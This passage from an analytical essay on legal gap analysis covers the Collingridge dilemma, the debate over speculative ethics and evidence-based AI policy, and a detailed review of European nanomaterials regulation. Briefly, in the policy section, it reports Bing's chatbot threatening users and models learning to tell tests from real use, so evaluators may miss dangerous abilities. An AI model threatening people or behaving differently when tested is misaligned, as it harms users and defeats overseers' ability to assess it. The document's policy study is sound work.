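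Suppose that one year after a technology appears, reviewers can identify 10 per cent of its eventual hazards, and legislators can still affordably fix 90 per cent of those. A gap analysis at that point could deal with 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the hazards. If the two figures are reversed after ten years, an analysis then could also deal with 9 per cent. If both are 50 per cent after five years, an analysis then could deal with 25 per cent.

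With these invented numbers, the best time to review is in the middle, but the result depends on how fast control declines. If a technology spreads to millions of users within weeks, the best time is much earlier. The calculation also gives irreversible disasters no more weight than other hazards. Both problems are reasons to review more than once, with an early review for the worst hazards and later ones that use new evidence.

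Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many scholars cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. Collingridge favoured making decisions that people can correct later, keeping several technical options open, designing technology to tolerate mistakes, and making experts less dogmatic. Early reviewers who followed this advice might recommend temporary permits or a duty to report accidents, and leave detailed standards until more is known.

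Parson thinks history refutes the most extreme version of the dilemma. Collingridge saw nuclear power as a leading example, yet its operators and regulators have mostly managed its risks well by building several layers of protection into plants, even though they could not calculate every way a reactor might fail. Parson finds control harder when a risk has a newly discovered mechanism, when it depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, or when the capability is diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI has at least the last two features, so it is harder to control than a new kind of engine.

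Maas, one of the critics of area-by-area analysis, also argues in his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* against what he calls "epistemic and political pessimism", the belief that AI's future is too speculative or too inevitable for anyone to make useful decisions now. According to Chesterman, who reviewed the book, Maas proposes to focus on AI's capabilities and is sceptical of banning particular techniques.

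### Must the method be biased, or do people just run it that way?

The critics' evidence could support the claim that anyone who compares existing law with a technology is bound to favour present harms. It could instead support the weaker claim that reviewers are able to look ahead but usually don't, because of their habits, budgets or instructions.

Most of the five sources fit the weaker claim. Reviewers can list trends, accept conditional findings in place of accident data, appoint a coordinator and consult outsiders while still doing a legal gap analysis. The Law Commissions did several of these for driverless cars. The regulated unit is harder to escape, but a reviewer who starts from the hazard can at least ask whether the statute uses the right one. Reviewers cannot test the law against a capability nobody can describe, but forecasters cannot put a probability on it either, so this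 limit is not peculiar to gap analysis. The best remaining support for the stronger claim is Stokes's argument that a reviewer who measures a technology against existing law starts with that law's purposes and may never question them.

One success does not show how reviewers usually behave. The cleanest test would have two teams review the same technology in the same year, with one told to cover current products and the other told to include future capabilities that had already been described. If ten years later the second team had named no more of the hazards that appeared than the first had, the stronger claim would look right. Governments rarely pay for the same review twice, so the practical substitute is to compare past reviews that had different instructions.

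The scoring categories help show whether a review overlooked hazards because of its remit or its method. Suppose ten hazards appear in the decade after a review, and the reviewers had named three. If six of the other seven are exclusions, the remit is the likely cause, as it would be for a review of synthetic biology whose scope left out designed proteins. If six are misses, the method is suspect, especially if scientists had already published warnings about those hazards, because the reviewers could then have known about them.

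If gap analyses favour present harms, they should also produce hits with lead times close to zero and very few false alarms, since a harm that is already happening cannot be a false alarm. A review that named many distant hazards, some of which never occurred, would be evidence against this bias, although readers might find it less useful.

The weaker claim, that the fault lies in narrow instructions rather than in the method, would still be serious if ministers nearly always wrote such instructions, because a government that relied on the reviews would miss the same hazards. But a ministry can correct a narrow remit by rewriting the terms of reference, whereas a fault in the method would require it to use something other than gap analysis to look for future hazards.

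## The case for staying with demonstrated harms

Some philosophers and AI researchers think attention to present harms, which Kolt and the other critics treat as a defect, is mostly a strength. They argue that reviewers and legislators have limited time, and that a rule written for an imagined hazard may be useless against the one that occurs. Philosophers were already having this debate about nanotechnology in the 2000s.

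### Nordmann on "if and then"

When the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote *If and Then* (2007), ethicists were debating whether everyone would have a right to technologies that made people immortal or linked their minds to machines. He thought many of these debates relied on a misleading argument, in which a writer starts with a technology that may be possible, then drops the "if" and treats its consequences as demanding attention now. For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann accepted that conditional statement, but objected to turning it into a claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

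One of Nordmann's three objections to such arguments was that they pass off remote possibilities as foresight. Participants in a workshop on brain-computer interfaces noted that paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. They thought the speed might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann answered that spelling by concentration may not be a step towards transmitting thoughts at all, in which case there is no trend to extend.

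He also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that might one day read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods, and few ethicists had begun to look at that.

His third objection was that some of the questions make no sense, because nobody is in a position to say, for example, whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi. This may be true of human enhancement, but it matters little for law. The Law Commissions could ask who is legally responsible for a driverless car without first deciding what would make humanity better.

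Nordmann did allow some attention to the future. Ethicists could examine the promises scientists make to win funding, or wait until a specific problem appeared, as the toxicity of nanoparticles had. He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

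His argument applies when somebody uses a conditional finding from a gap analysis, such as "If nobody is driving, nobody commits the offence", to demand legislation without showing that driverless cars are likely. It does not count against the finding itself, which is still conditional.

The weak point is deciding which futures to dismiss, because calling a future incredible is itself a forecast. One of Nordmann's examples of the fallacy was the proposal to adjust criminal codes in case machines became agents. He also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for asking people to consider human-level AI by 2050. Companies now sell AI agents, and lawyers have to work out who is responsible for what those agents do. But the same list of examples included indefinite lifespans and an age of abundance from molecular manufacturing, and neither has arrived.

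Nordmann thought he could avoid forecasting by asking whether a vision underpins research that somebody is already funding. Advanced AI easily passes that test. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. So a reader could accept Nordmann's whole argument and still want lawyers to study more capable AI.

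### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that whether an issue is speculative is beside the point. In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether the issue is current, likely or remote. If they refused to discuss speculative scenarios, scientists would have no ethical guidance while choosing a direction. According to the Collingridge dilemma, that is also when changing course is easiest.

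She pointed out that even ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. A policy of considering only "credible" threats would exclude such outcomes. She added that people judge how likely something is partly by whether they want it and whether it is familiar. If so, reviewers who kept only the hazards they judged likely would tend to keep the familiar ones.

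This answers the complaint about scarce attention only for someone who can estimate roughly how likely and severe a hazard is. Nordmann's first objection was that speculative writers skip that work. Armin Grunwald, who later reviewed the debate, accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call the result applied ethics. To meet his condition, a gap analysis would record next to each future hazard whether the reviewers relied on test results, a trend or a guess.

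### What "evidence-based" AI policy asks for

A similar argument arose in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate developers of the most advanced AI models. Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of the mass-casualty harms it was meant to prevent, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. During the dispute, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that legislators who do not understand a risk may do more harm than good. Like the Productivity Commission, they wanted to count only marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

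Policymakers can focus on demonstrated harms and still prepare for future hazards. The same statement predicted that much more powerful and risky models were likely in the near future, and called for an early-warning system "as soon as possible". It also proposed a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will arrive could then still agree on what to do if it did.

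Bommasani and others developed the position in a paper in *Science*. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced it as the work of 20 scholars. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to delay regulation. To avoid a repeat, they wanted governments to help produce evidence faster by encouraging tests before release, requiring large developers to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting independent researchers. They also favoured "if-then" protocols, which commit a government in advance to a response if certain evidence appears. Despite the name, these protocols avoid Nordmann's fallacy, because the response stays conditional until somebody shows that the condition has been met.

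Two years after the first statement, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) launched a research organisation and set out a broader view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular tests to give early warning of it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by AI agents.

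Kapoor and colleagues want society to rely on many defences, and call resilience the most neglected of them. A hospital that can restore its records within an hour is better protected against any attacker, human or AI, so its managers do not need to predict which kind will attack. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. A gap analysis that only patches existing statutes is open to the same criticism.

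### The objection that the evidence is skewed

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that policy needs evidence but doubts that the available evidence is a fair sample of the dangers. Companies control much of that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the fault and never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases remain in the words it associates with that group.

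Harms without precedent are the hardest case. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions, which had helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and colleagues also use climate change to argue against demanding proof, whereas Nordmann used it as a model of waiting for evidence. They quote historians who found that early researchers on global warming and the ozone hole predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and that the prediction prompted people to look for it.

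Their remedy depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require reporting now, because the reports would help regulators understand the risk. They list fifteen process measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted fourteen at least in part, and Britain had adopted only one, an AI governance institute.

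They single out the 2024 statement by Bommasani and colleagues for criticism. Its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are so vague that existing work arguably meets them. Five of its seventeen signatories also had company ties that the text did not disclose. These ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not refute it. The *Science* paper does declare such interests.

That later paper also narrows the disagreement, since it recommends several of the same measures. One remaining dispute is over thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. The 2024 statement found no solid evidence for the numbers that governments had chosen. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, but think this hardly matters for a registration rule, because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. They overlook that a threshold can also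 miss a dangerous model. The drug-discovery model in Kolt's chemical weapons example was a specialised tool, and a threshold set for the largest general-purpose models would probably not have covered it.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say both camps face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Their report does not recommend a policy. People on both sides of the dispute contributed to it, with Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

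Two of its findings weaken the case for waiting until harm is demonstrated. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models before anyone had demonstrated harm, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Comparing the two errors

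Legislators can err by passing a rule against a hazard that never comes, or by having no rule against one that does. Invented figures can show when each mistake is worse. Suppose a rule costs $100 million over ten years whether or not the hazard comes. If the hazard comes, it does $2 billion of damage over those years, and the rule prevents half of it.

| Total cost, illustrative | Hazard never comes | Hazard comes |
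|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 million | $1,100 million |
| No rule | $0 | $2,000 million |

The unnecessary rule wastes $100 million, while the missing rule costs an extra $900 million. If p is the probability of the hazard, the rule saves p × $1,000 million on average, so it is worth its $100 million cost if p is above 10 per cent. Changing one assumption can shift that break-even point considerably.

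| Change to the example (all figures illustrative) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The drafters misjudge the hazard, so the rule prevents only a tenth of the damage | 50% |
| Better defences cut the damage to $500 million before any rule applies | 40% |
| The damage is spread evenly, and legislators can pass the rule two years after it starts | 33% |
| A reporting rule costs $5 million and prevents a tenth of the damage | 2.5% |
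| The damage is $2 trillion | 0.01% |

The 50 per cent figure supports Nordmann and the 2024 statement, because drafters are more likely to misjudge a hazard that nobody has seen. The 40 per cent figure shows how resilience can reduce the need for a speculative rule.

In the 33 per cent case, if the hazard comes, legislators who wait lose only the $100 million a year that the rule would have saved in the first two years, or $200 million in total. If it does not come, waiting saves $100 million. The expected loss and the expected saving are equal when the hazard has a one in three chance of occurring. This higher break-even probability favours staying with demonstrated harms when damage builds up slowly and legislatures respond quickly. If all the damage came on one day, acting afterwards would save nothing, and the break-even probability would return to 10 per cent.

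Now suppose the probability is 5 per cent. On average, the original rule would save $50 million and cost $100 million, so legislators should reject it. The reporting rule would save an average of $10 million and cost $5 million, so they should pass it. Bommasani could therefore be right to demand more evidence for the original rule, and Casper could also be right to want the reporting rule immediately.

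Roache's point about severe outcomes accounts for the 0.01 per cent, but nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million for something that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that there are no past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from human-level AI. A legislature that passed a $100 million rule against each of 300 such hazards would spend $30 billion, and perhaps none of the hazards would occur.

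Recording a gap is much cheaper than legislating. In the slow-damage case, a $20,000 analysis of one future hazard would save $100 million if the hazard came and the analysis let legislators act a year sooner. The analysis would pay for itself if the hazard had a 0.02 per cent chance of occurring. A government could therefore demand strong evidence before it legislates and still ask its reviewers to look well beyond demonstrated harms.

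## Nanomaterials: the reviews of 2006 and what became of their findings

Legal gap analysis has one of its longest track records in nanomaterials. In 2006, British reviewers examined how well existing law covered them, and the European Commission returned to the subject in 2008, 2012 and 2016, so anyone can now check the early warnings against twenty years of events.

A nanomaterial has at least one dimension of about 100 nanometres or less. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a sheet of paper is roughly 100,000 nanometres thick. Some nanomaterials are finer forms of familiar substances, such as the titanium dioxide in sunscreen. Others have distinctive structures, such as carbon nanotubes, which are hollow cylinders of carbon atoms.

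Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. J. Clarence Davies (2009), in *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, gives the example of aluminium, which is harmless as a drinks can but explosive enough for bombs as a nanoscale powder. This is partly because chemical and biological reactions take place at the surface, and smaller particles have more surface for the same weight. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. The same material cut into cubes 10 nanometres across would have a total surface area of 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts.

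Mucus in the airways traps most dust, but nanoparticles can also reach the air sacs of the lungs. In experiments on rodents, the lungs' scavenger cells cleared low concentrations of nanoparticles, but higher concentrations could overwhelm those cells and cause inflammation.

The European Commission's *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012), however, quotes a scientific committee which concluded in 2009 that the published data did not support a rule that smaller particles are more toxic. Carbon black, for example, had been used for decades and showed low toxicity. The committee wanted scientists to assess each material separately. The legal question is then what obliges anyone to do so.

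### How the Cardiff team worked

Britain's Department of Trade and Industry commissioned a review from Cardiff University. Frater and colleagues delivered it in December 2006, six years before Stokes published her critique of inherited regulation.

The team looked only at free engineered nanoparticles, which are made on purpose and not fixed inside a solid. This excluded carbon nanotubes in the frame of a tennis racket, for example. The team accepted that fixed particles might also do harm at some stage, but cited evidence that free ones were the greater risk because they can disperse and build up in living things.

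After a literature review, the team drew up its table of current applications. It counted early research as current, so the table listed gene therapy and quantum computing alongside detergents and stain-resistant fabric. The team admitted that sorting uses by sector might seem pointless when nanomaterials could end up in almost anything, but did it anyway because knowing the uses let it identify which laws to read.

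They tested the table in telephone interviews with policymakers and in a focus group of Cardiff experts. The interviewees were broadly satisfied with it and suggested a few additions, such as socks impregnated with silver. They were more useful on the law, warning that safety limits derived from ordinary materials might not suit nanoscale ones. This warning became one of the review's main findings.

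The team listed about sixty British and European legal instruments, from the Medicines Act 1968 to rules on storing silage. The list included REACH, the European Union's general law on chemicals, which was still a proposal when the team was writing. The EU adopted it on 18 December 2006, the same month as the review. The team had no time to survey other countries' laws.

For each instrument, the reviewers filled in a template with five criteria:

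- **Scope:** whether the law covers nanomaterials at all, especially if it works from a list of named substances.
- **Risk characterisation:** whether its concentration thresholds or emission limits would catch them.
- **Risk assessment:** whether anyone has to assess the risk.
- **Risk management:** whether the right person then has to act on the assessment.
- **Information base:** whether anyone has to produce data, for example by sampling a river, and whether the science exists to do it.

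The second criterion makes this review more than a check on coverage. A nanomaterial can fall within a law's scope yet trigger none of its duties because the quantities are too small.

The team then sorted the laws into six groups: entry to the market, health and safety, product quality and producers' responsibility, consumer protection, environmental protection, and waste. It also applied the five criteria to eight stages in a material's life, from the research laboratory to final disposal, which made it easier to see how a decision at one stage affected the next. For instance, a face cream might be safe on the skin, but its particles could pollute water after thousands of half-empty jars reached a landfill.

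### What they found

Many of the gaps came from thresholds that officials had set for bulk materials. Under British regulations of 1993, a company had to make a full notification to the regulator before selling one tonne or more of a new substance in a year, and supply more data as the tonnage rose. Weight is a poor guide to what a nanomaterial can do. Half a tonne of particles 20 nanometres across has about 500 times as much surface area as a tonne of grains 20 micrometres across, but only the grains would have triggered full notification. The percentage limits on cosmetic ingredients had the same weakness, as did the limits on food contaminants and on hazardous substances in electrical equipment.

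Another group of gaps depended on equivalence, the assumption that a product is as safe as a similar one regulators already know. European chemicals law treated a substance as new only if its chemical structure had changed. A change of size or shape did not count, so a nanoscale version of an old powder was likely to pass as an "existing" substance and need no further tests. The supplier decided whether a substance was new, often without the data to judge this well. Medicines and novel foods needed approval before sale, but a manufacturer might get approval for an ordinary product and later start making it with nanoparticles.

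Rules that relied on lists also caused problems. The pollution permit rules covered companies that made chemicals by chemical processing, so a company that made a nanomaterial purely by physical means, such as grinding, fell outside that description. The groundwater rules restricted two lists of substances, and the reviewers saw a problem however officials classified a nanomaterial. If officials treated it as a listed substance, the prohibitions applied, but officials might grant an exemption based on tests of the ordinary form. If they treated it as a new substance, it might not be on the lists.

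The gap in waste law concerned households. Businesses had to send hazardous waste to specially licensed landfills, but the stricter rules did not apply to hazardous waste from homes unless it was collected separately. A nanoparticle-based product that would go to a specially licensed landfill if a business discarded it could therefore end up in an ordinary landfill when it came from a home.

Workplace law had a gap that spread along the supply chain. If a supplier decides that its nanoscale powder counts as the old, harmless substance, it classifies the powder as non-hazardous and prepares no safety data sheet. Managers at a factory that buys the powder rely on data sheets to identify hazards, so they do not assess the risk of breathing it. The employer's duty to protect workers is sound in itself, but it depends on how the supplier classifies the powder.

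Frater and colleagues called a lack of toxicity data the principal cause of the gaps, "rather than any major regulatory oversight". They may have understated their own contribution. The one-tonne trigger would be a poor one even if toxicologists knew everything about nanoparticles, because it measures weight. A lawyer needs that data to choose a better threshold, but not to see that weight is the wrong measure. Most of the gaps are of this kind, and the reviewers found them by comparing the wording of the law with one fact, that the same substance can behave differently when it is very small.

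They recommended examining the properties and risks of free engineered nanomaterials before they went on sale, whether they were legally classed as new or existing. They suggested that companies might treat the materials as hazardous until there was enough evidence that a particular use was safe. The authors left the design of better rules to others because the department had asked only for a gap analysis.

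### Other British reviews reached milder conclusions

Cardiff's review was one of several in Britain that year. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, concluded that the principles of existing law suited nanomaterials and that Britain needed no new provisions. The Food Standards Agency's draft found no major gaps in principle. But a study for the environment department found gaps, which it attributed to legal exemptions and missing information.

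These reviews covered different fields, so they are not a fair test of one method against another. Part of the disagreement also seems to be about what counts as a gap. The Health and Safety Executive conceded that people would struggle to carry out their duties fully when so little was known about the materials. Someone who asks only whether a law applies will call that a lack of knowledge, but the Cardiff reviewers recorded it as a gap because the duty would not work.

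The government had already accepted the most important point. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report on the field's benefits and risks. In its reply of February 2005, the government agreed that free nanoparticles should count as new chemicals under British and European law. The Cardiff team therefore deserves less credit for originality on this gap than the date of its review suggests, but it did show how the problem recurred across dozens of separate laws.

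### What Europe did about it

Chemicals law was largely set at European level, so the EU had to make most of the fixes. The Commission's first review, in June 2008, found existing legislation adequate "to a large extent". The European Parliament was not satisfied and asked the Commission to consider treating all nanomaterials as new substances, registering them even in quantities below one tonne, and requiring a safety report with an exposure assessment for each one registered. These requests closely matched the Cardiff findings, though Parliament's members may not have read them.

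Meanwhile, the EU amended several laws on consumer products. Its food additives regulation of December 2008 provides that if the particle size of an approved additive changes, for example through nanotechnology, the new version counts as a different additive. The manufacturer then needs a new entry on the approved list, or a change to the additive's specification, before selling the new version. This closed the equivalence gap for additives within two years. A cosmetics regulation followed in 2009, and by 2012 the EU also had specific provisions for biocides, food labels and materials that touch food.

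General chemicals law changed much more slowly. According to the European Commission's *Nanomaterials* (2012), the second review was meant to determine which gaps needed filling and how to fill them without jeopardising innovation, growth and jobs. By February 2012, companies had ticked the voluntary "nanomaterial" box in only 7 registrations under REACH, though officials found more nanomaterials when they checked. Many registrations for substances with known nanoscale forms did not make clear whether they covered those forms, and few included specific information about using them safely. Cardiff's warning that nanoscale versions would pass as ordinary substances had come true, at least in the registrations.

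The European Commission nevertheless kept the volume thresholds. It reasoned that companies made or imported most of the disputed nanomaterials in quantities above one tonne, and that the smaller volumes mostly went into catalysts or sealed equipment, where few people would be exposed to them. This is a fair argument about the uses of 2012, but it doesn't cover a future product that is potent in small amounts and sold to the public. Carl Schlyter, a Green member of the European Parliament, was frustrated that the Commission was dismissing changes to legislation. His party's press release, Greens/EFA's *Commission only commits to nano-steps on nanomaterials regulation* (2012), mocked the Commission's caution in its title.

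The Commission thought that all the environmental legislation it had reviewed could cover nanomaterials in principle, but admitted that nobody had tested this in practice. No European environmental law had specific provisions for them. Officials preferred to deal with risks "upstream", through REACH and product rules, partly because nanoparticles are technically difficult to remove from water or waste. That preference is sensible as long as the upstream law produces the necessary information.

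Lawyers and scientists reviewed the legislation again in Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Support for 3rd regulatory review on nanomaterials* (2016), written for the Commission. Most of the gaps they found were already in the 2012 review. They concluded that most of the laws they examined did not adequately address nanoscale properties, largely because laws on waste, water and air relied on REACH and the EU's hazard classification rules, neither of which identified nanomaterials effectively. The Cardiff team had described the same dependence ten years earlier.

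The 2016 review also estimated that Europe produced and imported 92,000 tonnes of nanoscale titanium dioxide in 2015, of which about 31,000 tonnes went to waste disposal. For silver, the figures were 100 tonnes and 26 tonnes. The reviewers warned that these estimates could be wrong by a factor of seven.

### The REACH amendment of 2018

The European Commission amended the technical annexes of REACH on 3 December 2018, and the changes applied from 1 January 2020. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) introduced the term "nanoform" for a form of a substance in which at least half of the particles, by number, have one or more dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. The term also covers fullerenes, graphene flakes and single-walled carbon nanotubes with a dimension below 1 nanometre.

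A company that registers a substance must now describe each nanoform, or each set of similar ones, by particle size, shape, surface treatment and surface area. To use data from one form to show that another is safe, it must justify this scientifically, and a similar molecular structure is not enough. These rules answer the Cardiff team's main complaint about equivalence.

The tests changed as well. For nanoforms, the basic test for acute toxicity is now by inhalation instead of by mouth, unless people are unlikely to breathe the material in. Companies can no longer skip certain tests on water fleas and algae just because a nanoform doesn't dissolve in water. A standard test for genetic damage uses bacteria, but some nanoparticles cannot get through a bacterium's cell wall, so the material would seem harmless because it never reached the genes. In such cases companies must use another method,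 such as testing on mammalian cells. Under the regulation, companies should also consider which unit of measurement suits a nanoform, and preferably give results in several units rather than by weight alone.

Yet whether a company has to register still depends on weight. If one company makes 5,000 tonnes of titanium dioxide a year, including 300 kilograms of a nanoform, it must describe the nanoform, because its registration covers the substance in all its forms. A company whose only titanium dioxide is 300 kilograms of the same nanoform need not register, because it makes less than one tonne. It would still have to notify the European Chemicals Agency, whatever the quantity, if the material met the criteria for a hazardous substance, but it would first have to determine whether the material met them.

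The Commission announced the 2018 amendment under the title "Closing the gap for nanomaterials", according to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH nano revisions adopted*. Closing the gap for the supply chain took a further regulation, in June 2020. It requires each relevant section of a safety data sheet to state whether it applies to nanoforms and to which ones, according to nanopartikel.info's *EU regulation* (2020). The 2018 amendment was still in force in the EU in July 2026, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

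The household waste gap has been addressed less directly. Since 1 January 2025, EU law has required member states, which by then no longer included Britain, to collect hazardous household waste separately. But this helps only if the discarded product has been classified as hazardous, and the 2016 reviewers found that few nanomaterials had been.

The table compares the main gaps identified in December 2006 with later events. "None established" means that regulators have not traced an injury to the gap, so its lead time is twenty years and growing.

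| Gap named in 2006 | Hazard and lead time | Main legal repair | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new size or shape does not make a chemical "new" | Nanotubes injured mice in 2008; 17 months | REACH amendment, in force for companies after 13 years | Closed for registered substances |
| A manufacturer can remake an approved food additive with nanoparticles | None established | Additives regulation, after 2 years | Closed |
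| Percentage limits in cosmetics suit bulk materials | None established | Cosmetics regulation, after 3 years | Closed for health, not for the environment |
| Duties begin at one tonne | None established | None | Open |
| Lists omit nanomaterials | None established | Reviews of the lists for electrical goods and water can now consider particle size | Partly closed |
| Safety information does not reach employers | One disputed case in China, 2009; under 3 years | Data sheet rule, after 13½ years | Closed where a data sheet is required |
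| Household waste goes to ordinary landfill | None established | Separate collection in the EU, after 18 years | Partly closed |
| Toxicity data are missing | Nanotubes, 2008; titanium dioxide in food, 2021 | REACH amendment, as above | Partly closed |

Lawmakers closed the gaps quickly in fields where companies already had to show that an ingredient was safe, or where regulators kept a list of permitted ingredients. In food law, a sentence about particle size was enough to bring nanoscale additives into a working approval system. In general chemicals law, the Commission had to settle a definition, work out which tests made sense and persuade member states to accept costs for industry. Some of the thirteen-year delay may have been unavoidable. But poor foresight does not explain it, because the reviewers had identified the gap and the British government had accepted the principle before the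 reviews began.

### Do the hazards match the warnings?

The strongest evidence of harm concerns carbon nanotubes. In May 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that long nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring lesions, as long asbestos fibres did, while short or tangled ones had little effect. Scavenger cells can engulf short fibres but not fibres longer than themselves. The abdominal lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. The small pilot study did not show that the mice developed cancer or that inhaled nanotubes could reach the lining around the lungs. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of multi-walled nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal experiments.

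The legal side closely matches the Cardiff findings. As adopted in December 2006, REACH exempted carbon and graphite from registration as substances of minimal risk, and companies could treat nanotubes as a form of either. This is the mistake about equivalence that the reviewers had described. The Commission removed both substances from the exempt list in October 2008 because the entries could also cover nanoscale forms.

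The scientific match is looser. The Cardiff review's findings mention changes of size and shape, but not long fibres or asbestos. The Royal Society had said in 2004 that nanotubes deserved special toxicological attention because of the experience with asbestos. The review therefore showed that nanotubes might go untested under the law, but didn't explain why they in particular were worth testing. It seems right to count the review's identification of the legal gap as a hit, with a lead time of 17 months, and to credit the Royal Society with identifying the hazard almost four years ahead.

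The workplace case is weaker. In 2009 Chinese doctors described seven women who had developed serious lung disease after working with a coating that contained nanoparticles. Two of the women died, and the doctors found nanoparticles in the patients' lungs. Other scientists doubted that the particles were to blame, because the women had worked in a small, badly ventilated room full of fumes, which alone might have caused the disease. If the diagnosis was right, this is the kind of harm the Cardiff team feared would occur when employers know too little about a material, but it happened under another country's laws.

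Titanium dioxide in food at first looks like a risk the reviewers clearly anticipated, since they had worried about both equivalence and what swallowed nanoparticles might do to the intestine. Manufacturers used the additive, known as E171, to whiten sweets and sauces. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider E171 safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU withdrew its approval in 2022.

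But the legal gap was different from the one the reviewers had foreseen. They imagined a manufacturer remaking an approved ingredient at the nanoscale, and the EU wrote its additives rule for the same situation. E171 had always contained some nanoparticles as a by-product of ordinary manufacture. Nobody had changed its particle size, so the rule, which depends on a change, did not apply. The regulator re-examined E171 as part of a general programme to review every old additive.

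The REACH definition might not have covered E171 even if it had applied to food. The authority estimated that nanoparticles made up at most half of the additive's particles, which is at or below the threshold for a nanoform. A threshold written for nanomaterials can therefore fail as the old weight thresholds did.

Experts also disagree about whether the hazard is real. British advisers did not accept the European conclusion, and in 2023 a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization again found no reason to limit consumption. The Commission had separately classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, but an EU court annulled that classification in 2022 because of errors in the scientific assessment, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeals in August 2025. E171 is therefore at best a loose match for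 the 2006 reviews' findings. Their general warning about missing data applied to it, but would have applied to almost any nanomaterial.

### Active nanostructures

Materials that change their behaviour in use fell outside the Cardiff review, mostly by default. Its table of applications included targeted drug delivery and "smart" packaging, but the findings concern particles that stay more or less the same.

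Three years later, Davies took up the later generations. He had written the original version of what became the main US law on toxic chemicals, and he thought US regulators were already unable to cope with simple nanomaterials. He cited two conflicting forecasts from 2007. The chemist James Tour expected hybrids of passive and active nanotechnologies to reach the market in 7 to 12 years, and active ones in 15 to 50 years or more. Mihail Roco, who had helped launch the US government's nanotechnology programme, thought even the most advanced kinds would begin to appear by 2015 or 2020. These included systems in which every molecule has its own structure and role.

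Roco was too optimistic about the most advanced kinds, though his forecast is hard to judge because, as Davies noted, even experts had difficulty telling the last three of Roco's four generations apart. Something like an active nanostructure reached the public in December 2020, in the messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19. They carry their RNA in fatty nanoparticles whose electrical charge changes in the acidic compartments of a cell, which helps release the RNA. If these nanoparticles count as active, they reached the public fourteen years after the Cardiff review.

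The exclusion did little harm in this case, because medicines regulators assess each product as a whole and can demand data on how it behaves in the body. Davies had predicted that oversight would need to focus on products instead of substances, since one substance can have very different effects in different products. He wanted a new science-focused federal department to do this work, but the United States has not created one.

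His legal questions were useful regardless of the timetable. He asked which form the law regulates if a material changes form when exposed to light or acid, who is responsible for testing a new substance if particles assemble themselves into it after sale, and whether a structure made of a few molecules counts as a chemical.

The 2018 amendment to European law, adopted nine years after Davies's paper, partly answers the first two questions. It recognises that using a substance may turn one nanoform into another or create a new one. Business users are expected to tell the manufacturer or importer, so that the registration covers the change, or else to assess that use themselves. Companies must also consider how particles dissolve, clump together or change at the surface once they reach the environment. The third question remains difficult, as does the case of a material that changes without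 the user noticing.

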